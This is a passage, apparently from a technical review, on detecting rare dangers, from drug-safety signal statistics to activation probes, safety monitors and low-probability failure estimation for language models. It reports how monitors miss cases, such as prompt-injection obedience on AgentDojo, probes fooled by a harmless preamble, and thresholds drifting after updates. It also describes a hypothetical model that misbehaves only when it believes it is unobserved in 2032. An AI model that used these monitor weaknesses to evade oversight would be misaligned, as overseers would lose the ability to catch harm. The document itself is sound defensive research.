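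The FDA's records on ten confirmed drug–event pairs give a rough idea of how often signals are missed or delayed. The lead is the average time from the first signal to the drug's withdrawal from the market. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is a raw measure like PRR, but it uses odds.

| Method | Pairs detected | Lead before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| ROR (raw) | 10 of 10 | 10 quarters |
| PRR (raw) | 9 of 10 | 9 quarters |
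| IC (shrunken) | 9 of 10 | 9.9 quarters |
| GPS (shrunken) | 7 of 10 | 4.7 quarters |

GPS gave its signals more than a year later than ROR. This is not strong evidence against shrinkage, because the IC also shrinks and did as well as PRR. Much of the delay may come from the usual GPS rule, which requires a lower limit of 2 instead of 1. The comparison also covers only ten pairs and ignores false signals, so a method that flagged every pair in the database would have come first.

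A variant of GPS also detected more true signals than four other automated methods, and detected them sooner. With the expected share of false signals limited to 5%, it found 87% of the reference signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the responsible committee began to investigate. The 87% excludes signals with three or fewer reports, for which shrinkage is strongest.

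In the broadest comparison, *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 algorithms on 220 products in seven databases belonging to companies, a national regulator and international organisations. Performance depended strongly on the threshold, but raw and shrunken statistics could perform about equally well. They suggest choosing whichever statistic is easiest to compute and interpret.

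This seems odd because shrinkage changes the order of the pairs. It probably happens because analysts seldom rely on a raw ratio alone. They also require a minimum number of reports or a statistically significant result, and these conditions screen out small counts much as shrinkage does. A raw measure used with such conditions will also miss a danger that has produced only two reports.

Adding a half to the counts doesn't always make a method more cautious. *Verification of the "Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores"* examined 3,924 combinations of two drugs reported with Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. A shrunken measure flagged 712 of them, and two other models flagged 2,112 and 1,758. A fourth model flagged 637, and adding a half to its counts raised that to 1,239. These figures don't show how many of the flagged combinations were real dangers.

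### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The language model GPT-4o generated the training conversations. The six test datasets came from elsewhere and included medical notes and people's attempts to provoke harmful answers.

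The probes' scores were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's labels, but the ranking was good, with an average AUC above 0.91. So for most of the datasets, an operator could correct the scores or choose a threshold based on the false-alarm rate. On one dataset, about mental health, ranking and calibration were both poor, so correcting the scores would not help.

Rarity can't explain the low scores, because half of the conversations in every test set were high-stakes. A more likely cause is that the test conversations differed from the invented ones used for training. McKenzie and colleagues didn't vary a regularisation penalty, so their results don't show whether shrinkage contributed.

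Because of the even split, the scores would also need a large correction before anyone could read them as probabilities in deployment. If the base rate falls from 50% to 0.01%, the odds of danger fall by a factor of about 10,000. A conversation with a 50% risk in the test set would then have a 0.01% risk, and one with a 99% risk would have about a 1% risk. Without that correction, a probe that understates risks in a balanced test could overstate them thousands of times over in deployment.

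Detectors that ranked conversations well overall still missed many high-stakes ones at a low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of them and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 100 in a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and the monitor 55, each with about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter, at false-alarm rates of 20–40%, and sending what they flag to a monitor that uses more compute.

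Some of the mistakes came from the features the probe relied on, so no choice of threshold would fix them. A harmless message about leaving through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery got a high score, apparently because of the word "emergency". Asking for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona before asking how to harass people lowered the score.

### Calibration scores that hide rare dangers

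A fixed probability threshold can work well if the probabilities are accurate. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained probes to estimate the probability that a safety classifier's verdict was wrong, and reversed the verdict when that probability passed 50%. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had let through. The change in the share of safe items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

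Separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts agreed with the intended policy better than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons. The probes were kept separate because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a danger, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

Sandoval and Topcu's probes had a calibration error of 1.1–1.4%, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases. That is low given how common these classifiers' errors were, but the measure is nearly useless for rare dangers. In the million conversations, a monitor that gave every conversation a probability of zero would have a calibration error of 0.01%. The penalised model that rates the strong sign at 0.03% instead of 50% has an error of about 0.001%, roughly a thousandth of the probes' error.

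### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Setting a threshold by false-alarm rate requires enough harmless examples, but it doesn't require dangerous examples or accurate probabilities. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number of harmless examples.

Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. The true false-alarm rate can exceed a limit α only if none of the m examples came from the highest-scoring share α of harmless cases. The probability of that is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence it has to be at most 5%, so

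m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Harmless examples needed | False alarms in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

A monitor for a danger as rare as 1 in 10,000 needs something like the last row, or false alarms will far outnumber hits. Thirty thousand harmless conversations are easy to collect from a popular chatbot but not from a new system with few users. The examples must also be independent and resemble later traffic. Several attempts at one task count as one example, and each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a task takes ten independent attempts, about 40% of harmless tasks would set off at least one.

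Gao applied these standards to four datasets. In one, AgentDojo, an AI agent reads tool output containing hidden malicious instructions, and a monitor predicts whether the agent will obey them. One probe had an AUC of 0.922 but, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At a threshold meant to give 10%, the main monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7–20%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, a gap like the one between 10% and 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gao had decided beforehand that a firm conclusion about recall required at least 40 positive cases, and the test had 38.

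Too few harmless examples can also make a threshold needlessly strict. For high-stakes conversations, Gao had 69 harmless examples, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit had to be their highest score. The best monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, and its recall was 64%. Another dataset had only 23 harmless examples, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

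Gao also found a case in which AUC was a poor guide to which detector was better. Training a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request to rank well at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. He had already seen the test results when he tried this, and a similar attempt for the 5% threshold made recall worse.

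### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold set with enough examples can still fail when the traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds for a monitor that compares the text of AI agents' replies. None of the 192 harmless replies used for calibration set off an alarm for either of two models. If the replies were independent, Gao's formula would imply a false-alarm rate below 1.6%, with 95% confidence. On 192 new harmless replies with different request templates and source formats, the two models' false-alarm rates were 7.8% and 35.9%. Raising the threshold had also reduced one model's detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, yet it did not keep false alarms low on the new replies.

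The shift can be much more ordinary than that. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from one public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of the harmless messages in another. An operator who wanted to flag only 1% of the harmless messages in the second collection would need thresholds that flagged only 0.2–0.5% of those in the first, and would miss more dangers in the second collection as a result.

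Updating the monitored model can also shift the scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false-alarm rate at the old threshold. Reviewers would soon notice a doubling, but a halving could go unnoticed for longer because fewer alarms seem like an improvement, even though the monitor may also be missing more dangers.

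### A monitor for cyber misuse

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe scores every token for signs that a user is seeking help with a cyberattack or that the model is giving it. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, giving harmful and harmless ones equal total weight, so its scores are not probabilities of harm in ordinary traffic. They then chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of a separate set of harmless sessions. It doesn't matter if all the scores are too low, because the thresholds are set from the scores themselves.

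The test sessions came from several sources, including the company's automated attacks and data from deployment. The researchers also checked for false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users.

| Test data | Harmful sessions caught, 1% / 5% setting | Harmless sessions flagged, 1% / 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | 92.1% / 97.8% | 0.21% / 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% / 92.5% | 1.32% / 6.93% |
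| Ordinary coding sessions | (none harmful) | 0.09% / 0.56% |

On deployment data the probe missed more harmful sessions and also flagged more harmless ones. If its scores had simply been too low, it would have missed more harmful sessions but flagged fewer harmless ones. The probe must therefore have been worse at telling the two apart, which recalibrating its scores would not fix. Alfano and colleagues report that adding deployment and outside data to the training set improved detection beyond the automated attacks. They trained with a weight decay of 0.01 but didn't test other values, so we don't know whether weight decay weakened the probe on unusual attacks.

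Nearly half of the sessions in the main test were harmful, which makes the monitor's alarms look far more reliable than they would be for a rare danger. In a million sessions with 100 harmful ones, the 1% setting would catch about 73 if the harmful sessions resembled those in the deployment data. It would raise about 13,000 false alarms if the harmless sessions also resembled those in the deployment data, or about 900 if they resembled ordinary coding. The 5% setting would catch about 20 more harmful sessions, but each extra catch would add around 2,800 false alarms in the first case and 240 in the second.

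## Can a detector be trained on a handful of dangerous examples?

Reflection AI had more than a million labelled passages for training its cyber monitor, but somebody who wants to catch a new kind of danger might have only three examples. That can be enough to train a detector that ranks conversations usefully, if the danger looks much the same each time and there are plenty of harmless conversations for comparison. The detector's probabilities will rarely be accurate, though. Developers usually handle the shortage of dangerous examples by training as if danger were common, which makes the probabilities far too high until somebody corrects them.

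### What logistic regression learns from a few examples

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, analysed an unpenalised logistic regression as the number of harmless examples grows without limit and the number of dangerous ones stays fixed. The intercept goes to minus infinity because dangerous examples become an ever smaller share of the data, but the other coefficients usually settle at finite values.

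In Owen's simplest example, there is one feature, the harmless cases follow a standard normal distribution, and a single dangerous case lies one standard deviation above their mean:

| Harmless cases | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.0003 |

The limit is the coefficient β that solves

x̄ = (average of x·e^(βx)) / (average of e^(βx))

where x̄ is the mean of the dangerous examples and both averages are over harmless cases. In other words, if each harmless case gets a weight of e^(βx), β is the value that moves their weighted mean to x̄. For normally distributed harmless cases with mean μ and variance σ², this gives β = (x̄ − μ)/σ².

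The dangerous examples affect the limit only through their mean. Each one pushes the coefficient by x(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. When danger is extremely rare, p is close to zero even for the dangerous examples, so each contributes almost its full x, and their combined push depends only on the sum. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. Replacing all 608 with a single invented compound at their mean produced scores that correlated at 0.9999 with the originals.

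The theorem has two conditions. First, some harmless cases must lie beyond the mean of the dangerous cases in every direction. If harmless cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the dangerous ones are at 0.5 and 2, the dangerous cases' mean of 1.25 is outside that range and the coefficient grows without limit. A penalty, including Firth's, would keep it finite. Second, extreme values must be rare enough among the harmless cases. When Owen replaced the normal distribution with the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the coefficient shrank toward zero, so harmless outliers can erase a real signal even when no penalty is used.

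In the limit, every predicted probability goes to zero, but the ratio between two cases' probabilities stays finite, so the model can still rank them. Owen suggests that fraud investigators work down the ranking until their budget runs out.

### What extra harmless data can add

More harmless data give better estimates of μ and σ², but they can't improve x̄. Suppose there are n dangerous and N harmless examples, both normally distributed with a variance of 1, and their means are z apart. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the coefficient is roughly

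1/n + e^(z²)(1 + z²)/N

The term with N comes from *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022). The 1/n term is the uncertainty in the mean of the dangerous examples, so with ten of them the variance can't fall below 0.1.

If the two groups barely differ, a hundred harmless examples already reduce the variance to 0.11. This fits King and Zeng's advice to political scientists to collect data on every war but only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs of countries. They estimated this could save 99% of the variable cost of data collection.

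But if the means are three standard deviations apart, the two terms don't become equal until there are about 800,000 harmless examples. The coefficient in that case depends on the very few harmless cases that look dangerous, and a small sample contains none of them. Goldman and Zhang estimate that getting within 0.1 of the limit would take roughly 100 million examples.

Harmless examples also show how much each feature ordinarily varies. Suppose the dangerous examples average 2 units above the harmless mean on each of two unrelated features, whose harmless variances are 1 and 16. Dividing each gap by the variance gives coefficients of 2 and 0.125. The second is smaller because a gap of 2 is common among harmless examples on that feature. A probe uses thousands of features, so it needs many harmless examples to learn how much each one varies.

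### When dangers come in several kinds

Relying on the mean works badly if the dangerous examples have little in common. If half of them lie three standard deviations above the harmless mean on some feature and half lie three below it, their mean equals the harmless mean, so the feature's coefficient is zero and the detector misses both kinds.

An uneven mixture is probably more typical. Suppose nine examples come from a danger that averages 3 on one feature and 0 on another, and one comes from a danger with those averages reversed. Harmless cases average 0 on both features, and every group has a variance of 1 on each. The ten examples then average about (2.7, 0.3), and the detector's coefficients are about the same. With a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the detector catches 74% of the common danger and 2% of the rare one. Two separate detectors, one per danger, would each have a false-alarm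 rate of 0.5% and catch about 67% of both dangers.

Owen recommends fitting one regression per cluster and combining their predictions. The calculation above makes this approach look better than it is, because it assumes that a single example sits exactly at its group's average. Somebody also has to notice that there are two clusters, which is difficult with ten examples and impossible if the second kind of danger hasn't happened yet.

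### Probes trained on one to ten examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether a surplus of harmless examples helps in practice. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which the probes had not trained on.

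These are the average changes from using all the negatives, for the five best probes. Recall is at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its changes are in percentage points:

| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
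| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negatives clearly helped when positives were scarce. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUC nearly vanished, although recall on dishonest answers still improved. On text messages, the extra negatives mostly reduced recall, perhaps because the probes had learned the features of ordinary emails.

Owen's theorem doesn't strictly apply to these probes. They had more input features than training examples, so a linear probe could separate the two classes perfectly, and its coefficients would be infinite without a penalty. The linear probes used a ridge penalty and class weights that gave positives and negatives equal total influence.

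This combination complicates the comparison. With five positives and five negatives, each example has a weight of 1. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the standard formula gives each positive a weight of about 175, while the penalty stays the same. This makes the limit on how much a ridge model can learn from a few examples about 175 times looser, so some of the improvement may come from weaker shrinkage. Tyagi and Heimersheim also ran comparisons with a tuned penalty, but they tuned it on a separate pool of labelled examples, which somebody with three positives wouldn't have.

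The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write additional spam based on one to ten real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many positives did worse, especially when there were very few real ones. Across all 13 probes, tripling was best.

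Some of the invented emails were very similar to each other, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the model that wrote them. Performance fell most for probes that compare a message with the average positive example, which makes sense because a batch of similar emails can pull that average away from real spam. Sparse autoencoder probes, which select from a large set of learned features, were an exception and kept improving even at twentyfold.

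Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives, though not consistently. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the experiments included only emails that the model could already classify correctly when asked. A model may not have a clear concept of a new danger. Half of the test examples were also positive, so precision would be far lower for a rare danger.

### Weighting, resampling and the correction

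Class weights are one of several ways to make a rare class count for more. Undersampling discards harmless examples, and oversampling copies dangerous ones. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates new examples at points between a real dangerous example and its nearest dangerous neighbours. Developers usually aim for an even split, so the model learns probabilities as if half of all cases were dangerous.

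The correction is simple if the developer kept every dangerous case and a random share r of the harmless ones. Removing harmless cases multiplies the odds of danger by 1/r, so multiplying them by r restores the original odds. In terms of probability, a prediction s becomes

p = r·s / (r·s + 1 − s)

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, give an equivalent formula and trace it to earlier work. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the training data are half dangerous, r is 1/9,999:

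| Model's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

The correction subtracts 9.2 from every prediction on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't change their order. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that changing the intercept is enough for logistic regression, because sampling by outcome preserves each feature's effect on the odds. The same correction works for class weights if r is the weight of a harmless example divided by the weight of a dangerous one.

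The formula requires random sampling within each class. King and Zeng warn against comparing all the liver cancer patients at a hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer, because the patients also differ in their willingness to seek medical care. A monitor trained on staged attacks and ordinary users' conversations has the same problem. It may learn to recognise the testers' writing style, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix that.

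The correction can also fail for tree-based models. Phelps and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict wildfires in part of Alberta. Only 0.06% of the training cases were fires. After the correction, the predicted number of fires still depended on settings that should not have affected it, and the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest.

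Phelps and colleagues found in simulations that individual decision trees trained on imbalanced data overestimated the rare class, by up to 23% on average. They point out that this contradicts the common belief that learners neglect rare classes, although they cite other work that found errors in both directions.

### Weights can weaken a penalty

If a model has a ridge penalty, weighting changes more than the base rate. In the version of the million conversations where the strong sign appears in only four, balanced weights count each dangerous conversation 5,000 times and each harmless one half a time. These are the estimates for the strong sign after correcting for the weights:

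| Model | 1 of 4 dangerous | 2 of 4 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no weights | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| λ = 1, balanced weights, corrected | 5% | 10% |
| λ = 0.2, no weights | 0.5% | 10% |

Weighting recovers the strong sign because the penalty is small compared with the weighted evidence. But it also raises the estimate to 5% for every irrelevant sign that appeared by chance in one dangerous conversation. Reducing λ to 0.2 instead gives the same estimate for a sign that appeared in two dangerous conversations and a much lower one for a sign that appeared in one by chance, and it needs no correction. So an analyst who finds that class weights help should check whether a weaker penalty would help more.

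### What balancing did to clinical models

Several studies have measured what happens when people balance the data and don't correct the probabilities. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated ordinary and ridge logistic regression with undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They measured the calibration intercept, which is the amount one would have to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average:

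| Share of events | Shift expected from balancing | Median calibration intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

The shifts expected from the correction formula explain nearly all of the error. At a 1% event rate, the predicted odds were about 90 times too high. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed the average error in almost every case, but balancing still had no benefit because it had not improved the ranking. Undersampling often made the ranking worse because it discards harmless examples.

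Balancing seems to help at the default threshold of 50%. In the same study's data on ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, models trained without balancing caught only about 30% of the cancers at that threshold. Either balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 19% raised this to between 69% and 75%.

This may also explain a result in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* that seems to contradict the probe study. With five or ten examples of a rare tumour class, adding more examples of the common class markedly reduced the share of rare tumours that uncorrected classifiers labelled correctly. As with the rare image classes earlier, a growing imbalance can cause this drop even if the classifiers rank examples no worse.

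Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, also found that resampling did not generally improve ranking. Their correction for the changed base rate generally made calibration much better and left the AUC unchanged.

The results are less consistent for other kinds of model. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. When 2% of cases were events, balancing the classes made support vector machines and random forests better at ranking cases but made several other methods worse. It also distorted the spread of some models' probabilities, which adjusting the intercept couldn't correct.

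*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The one clear exception was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but a measure that gives more weight to the precision of alarms fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

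None of these clinical studies had an event rate below 1%, and most of the models had dozens of events or more. They are good evidence against balancing by default, but weaker evidence about a monitor with three dangerous examples in a million conversations.

### Reweighting a neural network

Class weights may have no lasting effect on a neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights had a significant effect early in training, but it faded as training continued. For most weight ratios up to 256 to 1, the final network was indistinguishable from one trained without weights.

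The reason is that a large network can fit every training example. Once the log-odds favour an example's correct class by a margin m, its loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters when margins are around 10, but without a penalty, training keeps increasing all the margins, and a difference of 5.5 eventually becomes trivial.

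Stopping early or using a strong weight penalty keeps the margins small, so the class weights still matter. In the 2018 experiments, an L2 penalty (the ridge penalty applied to a network's weights) restored some of the effect of class weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) replicated this difference only when the training data were balanced, when reweighting is least needed.

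So the kind of penalty that can make a network ignore rare examples may also be necessary for reweighting to work. Class weights are awkward to use because their effect depends on the strength of a penalty that the developer probably chose for other reasons. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that even when regularisation lets class weights affect the network, it may not do better on new cases, because the penalty also changes the margins.

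Retraining only the last layer seems more promising. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that rely on misleading clues, such as the background in photographs of birds. Most waterbirds in their training images were over water and most landbirds were on land. An ordinary network classified 68.8% of images correctly in its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 90.6% for a network trained with a method designed to improve accuracy on the worst combination. After they retrained the last layer of each network on held-out images with equal numbers of every combination, the ordinary network got 91.1% right in its worst combination and the other got 90%.

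The ordinary network had therefore learned to recognise the birds but gave that feature too little weight. Strong regularisation wasn't necessary for learning good features, and on most of the datasets it didn't significantly improve them. This is encouraging for probes, because a probe is in effect a new last layer on an existing model. However, the networks had already been trained on a large general image collection, and the retraining needed labelled examples of every combination, including the rare ones.

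### Learning from near misses

Another option is to use more common events that tend to precede the rare one. Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, prove that at a fixed sample size, the relative error in logistic regression's probabilities grows without limit as an event gets rarer. But many rare events are the last in a series of steps. An online shopper sees an advertisement, may click on it, and occasionally buys something. A monitor might have thousands of conversations about a dangerous topic, hundreds in which the user tries to get round a safeguard, and two that lead to serious harm.

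The traditional model for such data, proportional odds, uses the same coefficients for every step and changes only the intercept. Nearly all the evidence about the coefficients can then come from the common early steps. Faletto and Bien let the coefficients differ between steps, with a lasso penalty on the differences between neighbouring steps. In their experiments on simulated and real data, this method could estimate rare probabilities better than proportional odds or a logistic regression fitted to the rare event alone.

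The method still shrinks coefficients, but toward the values the near misses suggest instead of toward zero. A sign that appears in two dangerous conversations and 200 near misses can keep a large coefficient. The method will help less with a sign that matters only at the last step, because the penalty pulls its coefficient toward the small one it has among near misses. Faletto and Bien give the example of people who test-drive an expensive car out of curiosity, whose behaviour may reveal little about who will buy one.

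## How can the probability of a failure that has never been seen be estimated?

If a system has run a million times without failing, simple counting puts its failure rate at zero. This is the most extreme form of underrepresentation, and it can happen without a regularisation penalty. Several methods can give better estimates, and on small models some have estimated rates near one in a billion using far fewer than a billion samples. But each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing failures. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be much too low without looking suspicious.

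### What a clean record shows

The formula that Gao used for false alarms also applies to failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Thirty operations without a complication are still compatible with a complication rate of nearly 10%.

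A million conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At a failure rate of 3 in a million, it could fail 7,500 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure.

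The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not on the number of future failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have wrongly taken three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If the rate is 3/n, the next n trials will produce more than three failures about 35% of the time.

An upper limit on the failure rate is not an estimate of it. After a million conversations without a failure, the upper limit is 3 in a million and add-one smoothing gives about one in a million, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. Distinguishing between these rates requires information besides the count.

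### Sampling from a version that fails more often

Importance sampling gets that information by drawing from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change:

failure rate = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) if x is a failure, 0 if it isn't]

Here p(x) is the probability of an input or answer x in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability under the substitute distribution. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and a substitute makes every dangerous answer exactly 500,000 times as likely. Half of the draws are then dangerous, each with a weight p(x)/q(x) of 1/500,000. Counting safe draws as zero, the average over all draws is one in a million. A thousand draws give a standard error of about 3% of that estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about a billion draws to match it.

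The estimate becomes unreliable when the substitute favours some failures over others. Say 20% of the dangerous answers are of kind A and 80% are of kind B, but the substitute produces A half the time and B only once in 100,000 draws. In 99% of runs of a thousand draws, B never appears, so the estimate is 0.2 in a million, five times too low. In the other 1%, a single B appears and gets so much weight that the estimate is about 80 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over all runs is exactly right, but nearly every run gives an underestimate.

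The researcher would see no sign of the problem in those runs, because all the weights look alike. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and point out that the observed weights can't be used to prove that the substitute covers failures nobody has seen.

The study of low-probability estimation in language models, meaning the estimation of rates too small to find by ordinary sampling, started with Wu and Hilton. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, that always output the token with the highest score, and they treated one arbitrary token as the "failure". All the randomness therefore came from the inputs, which they drew from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.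 Wu and Hilton measured these with 4.3 billion samples but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. (Even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion token, so the rarest reference values are rough.)

They tried two kinds of importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it tended to raise the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

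Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often working chat models give harmful answers to a fixed query, where the randomness comes from the answer. They first showed that checking a single answer to each query can miss harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful queries, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

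They then sampled from a deliberately less safe version of each model and reweighted the results. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Counting failures alone, and finding none in 500 samples, would show only that the rate was below 0.6%.

The checks become weak below 1 in 10,000, though. Angell and colleagues based each brute-force estimate on 10,000 answers and left out queries for which none of those answers was harmful. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could therefore enter the comparison only if its brute-force rate was, by chance, at least ten times too high. The method also relies on an automated judge. If the judge wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, more sampling won't bring the estimate much below that rate.

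A more practical problem is that the estimated rate depends heavily on how the query is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 7 million for the original wording to 1 in 700 for the worst rewrite. Even with a good estimator, a developer who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

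Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the event often. They tested the method on two fairly small models and more than 300 events whose true rates they could establish independently. In the tests that were easiest to verify, where the event was the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated runs typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

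### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling requires finding some failures, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, even though the chance of that output is clearly about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

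In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) gives an example closer to the worry about AI. A model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could show it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise that it was being tested. Suppose an analysis of the model's internals found three neurons, each checking a different detail, and that the bad behaviour followed when all three fired. Researchers could then estimate the probability of all three firing together, even if no tester had ever written a document that convinced the model.

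The simplest way to estimate the probability of an unseen failure is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions it requires. The Alignment Research Center imagines a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each of which is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one unusual situation activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

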